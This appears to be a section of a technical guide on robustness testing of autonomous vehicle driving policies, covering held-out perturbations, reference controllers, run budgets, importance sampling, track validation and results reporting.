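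Eight perturbations form 28 pairs. Testing each pair at one severity, on 220 routes with three trained policies, would take 18,480 runs. Estimating an interaction also takes about twice as many routes as estimating a single difference with the same precision, because it combines four scores instead of two. The group should therefore choose a few pairs, starting with those that share a cause, such as rain, or act on the same part of the control loop, as late plans and actuator dead time do.

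### Hold some perturbations back from training

If a policy trains on all the perturbations in the test, a good result may show only that it learned those particular errors. Evaluators can keep a whole type of error, a higher severity or a combination of errors out of training. DIVA's tests included actuator dead time, which was absent from its training, and a steering bias of 10% of full lock, slightly more than the 8% it had trained on.

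Held-out perturbation types should change the vehicle's behaviour in a different way from those used in training. A weak engine and a heavy load both reduce acceleration, so training a policy with one largely prepares it to accelerate with the other. A delay differs from a bias because its effect depends on how quickly the command changes.

The group should report results for familiar and held-out perturbations separately. It should not use the held-out ones during development, because choosing the best of ten policies by their held-out scores makes those perturbations part of the training.

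### Check that the task is possible

When a policy fails under a severe perturbation, the policy may be at fault or the task may be impossible. A reference controller that is given the exact perturbation can help tell these cases apart. It receives the true friction coefficient in advance on a slippery road, and the true bias and dead time when the steering is faulty. It should also be given the other road users' future movements, so that it doesn't fail because of a bad prediction.

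If the reference controller completes a route and the policy does not, the route was possible and the failure counts against the policy. If both fail, the route may still have been possible, because the reference controller may drive poorly. If the policy completes routes on which the reference controller fails, the evaluation needs a better reference controller.

Evaluators can use simple physics to calculate a limit without running a controller. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a car that enters the 140-metre slippery patch at 16 m/s and brakes fully can stop within it at μ = 0.12. At 0.08 it leaves the patch at 7.1 m/s, and at 0.05 at 11.0 m/s. The task may still be possible at these two lower levels, since a driver could slow down earlier or merge into the dry lane. PDM-Closed-17 got just over half of the vehicles through, so at least those passages were possible.

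A reference controller that knows the perturbation can have an unfair advantage over the policy being tested. A policy with ordinary sensors may be unable to detect black ice before the vehicle slides. Evaluators can run a second reference controller that receives only the policy's sensor data. If the fully informed controller succeeds and the second fails, the vehicle may need better sensors or a lower speed limit in freezing weather, and further training may not help.

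### Reduce the number of runs

With eight perturbations, three severities, 220 routes and three independently trained policies, the group would need

```
8 × 3 × 220 × 3 = 15,840 runs
```

and another 660 in the nominal condition. If each run takes two minutes, the perturbed runs take 22 days on one simulator or just under three days on eight.

A preliminary test without traffic can save much of this time. Its results are almost deterministic because no other cars react to small changes in the van's motion. One run per route and condition may therefore be enough. Wang and colleagues used this approach for DIVA before testing a few perturbations in traffic. The van group could screen all 24 combinations of perturbation and severity on 16 short routes, then test in full only the severities close to failure.

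| Stage | Conditions | Routes | Trained policies | Perturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen without traffic | 24 | 16 | 3 | 1,152 |
| Full test near failure | 8 | 220 | 3 | 5,280 |
| Random check of the other conditions | 16 | 20 | 3 | 960 |
| Total | | | | 7,392 |

This is less than half of the original number. The random check is necessary because a screen without traffic misses some failures. For example, a van with late brakes may follow an empty road perfectly but hit a car that stops in front of it. The group also shouldn't use the screen to rank policies, because the order can change in traffic, as it did for the controllers in DIVA's tests.

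Another way to save runs is to test dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct the result afterwards. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes this method, known as importance sampling, as one response to Kalra and Paddock's finding that road mileage alone is an unaffordable way to demonstrate reliability. Each failure counts with a weight:

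```
weight = share of real trips in this condition / share of test runs in this condition
```

Each failure's weight is the share of real trips with that road condition divided by its share of test runs. If 1% of a fleet's trips are icy but half of its test runs are, an icy failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a dry one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. These weights are accurate only if the estimate of how often trips are icy is accurate.

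### Confirm a sample on a physical vehicle

The group should repeat some cases on a test track, including cases that the policy passed in simulation. If it repeats only the failures, it will miss problems that the simulator doesn't model, such as the strain on the forestry vehicle's hydraulics. Severities close to s* are especially useful to test because a small simulator error can change the outcome there.

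Track results can also correct an estimate from simulation. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, train a network to predict the outcome of a real test from cheaper data, such as simulations or older drives. They then combine many predictions with a few real tests:

```
estimate = mean prediction over many cases
         + mean of (real result − prediction) over the real tests
```

Suppose the network predicts a 12% failure rate over 2,000 cases. On 50 track runs, it predicts 10%, but the van fails in 16%. Adding the 6-point difference to the original 12% gives an estimate of 18%. A poor predictor is less useful, but it introduces no systematic error if the 2,000 cases and the 50 track runs are random samples of the same operating conditions and the network did not train on those 50 runs.

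Luo and colleagues report up to 38.4% less variance in tests on driving and robot manipulation. At best, 100 real tests with the predictions are as informative as about 160 without them. This reduction is worthwhile, but real tests are still necessary. With 50 track runs and a 16% failure rate, it would narrow the 95% interval from about ±10 percentage points to ±8. Dry track runs also can't correct the predictions for wet streets, because the conditions differ.

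This calculation should exclude cases that engineers chose because they look risky. These cases help find faults, but they are not a random sample.

### Report the results in one table

The table shows how the group could present part of its results. All the numbers are invented. Each row has 660 runs.

| Condition | In training? | Mean score | Worst tenth of routes | Retention | Paired difference (95% interval) | Runs with a collision: policy / reference | Mean speed |
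|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Yes | 84 | 31 | – | – | 33 / 5 | 6.1 m/s |
| Steering bias of 0.8° | Yes | 82 | 29 | 98% | −2 (−4 to 0) | 38 / 5 | 6.1 m/s |
| Plans 0.2 s late | No | 71 | 12 | 85% | −13 (−16 to −10) | 104 / 9 | 6.0 m/s |
| μ = 0.4 | Yes | 76 | 8 | 90% | −8 (−11 to −5) | 91 / 42 | 6.0 m/s |
| Plans 0.2 s late and μ = 0.4 | No | 55 | 4 | 65% | −29 (−33 to −25) | 214 / 60 | 5.9 m/s |

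Low friction lowers the average score by only 8 points, but the score on the worst tenth of routes falls from 31 to 8. Mean speed hardly changes, so the policy does not slow down for the wet road. The reference controller also collides in 42 runs, so some of the policy's 91 collisions may have been unavoidable. Delay and low friction together lower the score by 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects, which is a reason to fix the delay before the vans drive in the rain.

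The table should include mean speed because it can explain other differences. In Bench2Drive, policies with higher driving scores appeared to give less comfortable rides. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues could no longer detect this trade-off after they corrected the comfort metric and compared models at the same speed. Similarly, a policy may seem robust to low friction only because it drives slowly.

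### Cost, arbitrary ranges and tuning to the test

Thousands of extra runs are a serious burden for a small group, but the computing time depends heavily on the simulator. Zhu and colleagues ran about 258,000 scenes with twelve vehicles each in 12.2 hours on one graphics processor. Their simulator does not produce camera images, so testing end-to-end policies that need them would take much more computing time. A group that can't run the full protocol could test two or three perturbations at several severities. This would be more useful than testing eight at one severity each, because it would show where the policy starts to fail.

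A more fundamental objection is that the choice of ranges can determine which policy ranks first, because one policy may do better under mild delay and another under severe delay. Basing the ranges on measurements from real vehicles reduces the problem, but they apply only to those vehicles. The best remedy is to publish the results at every severity tested, with severity in physical units, such as degrees or seconds, rather than labels like "high noise". Readers with a different vehicle can then look up the results for the range that matters to them.

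Developers will tune their policies to any public test. If a team measures its van's steering delay and trains the policy to handle it, the real van should drive better. But tuning is harmful when a policy improves only on the published routes and noise patterns. To make this kind of overfitting harder, a benchmark can publish the types of perturbation but keep some routes, severities and combinations secret, and limit how often each team can submit a policy.
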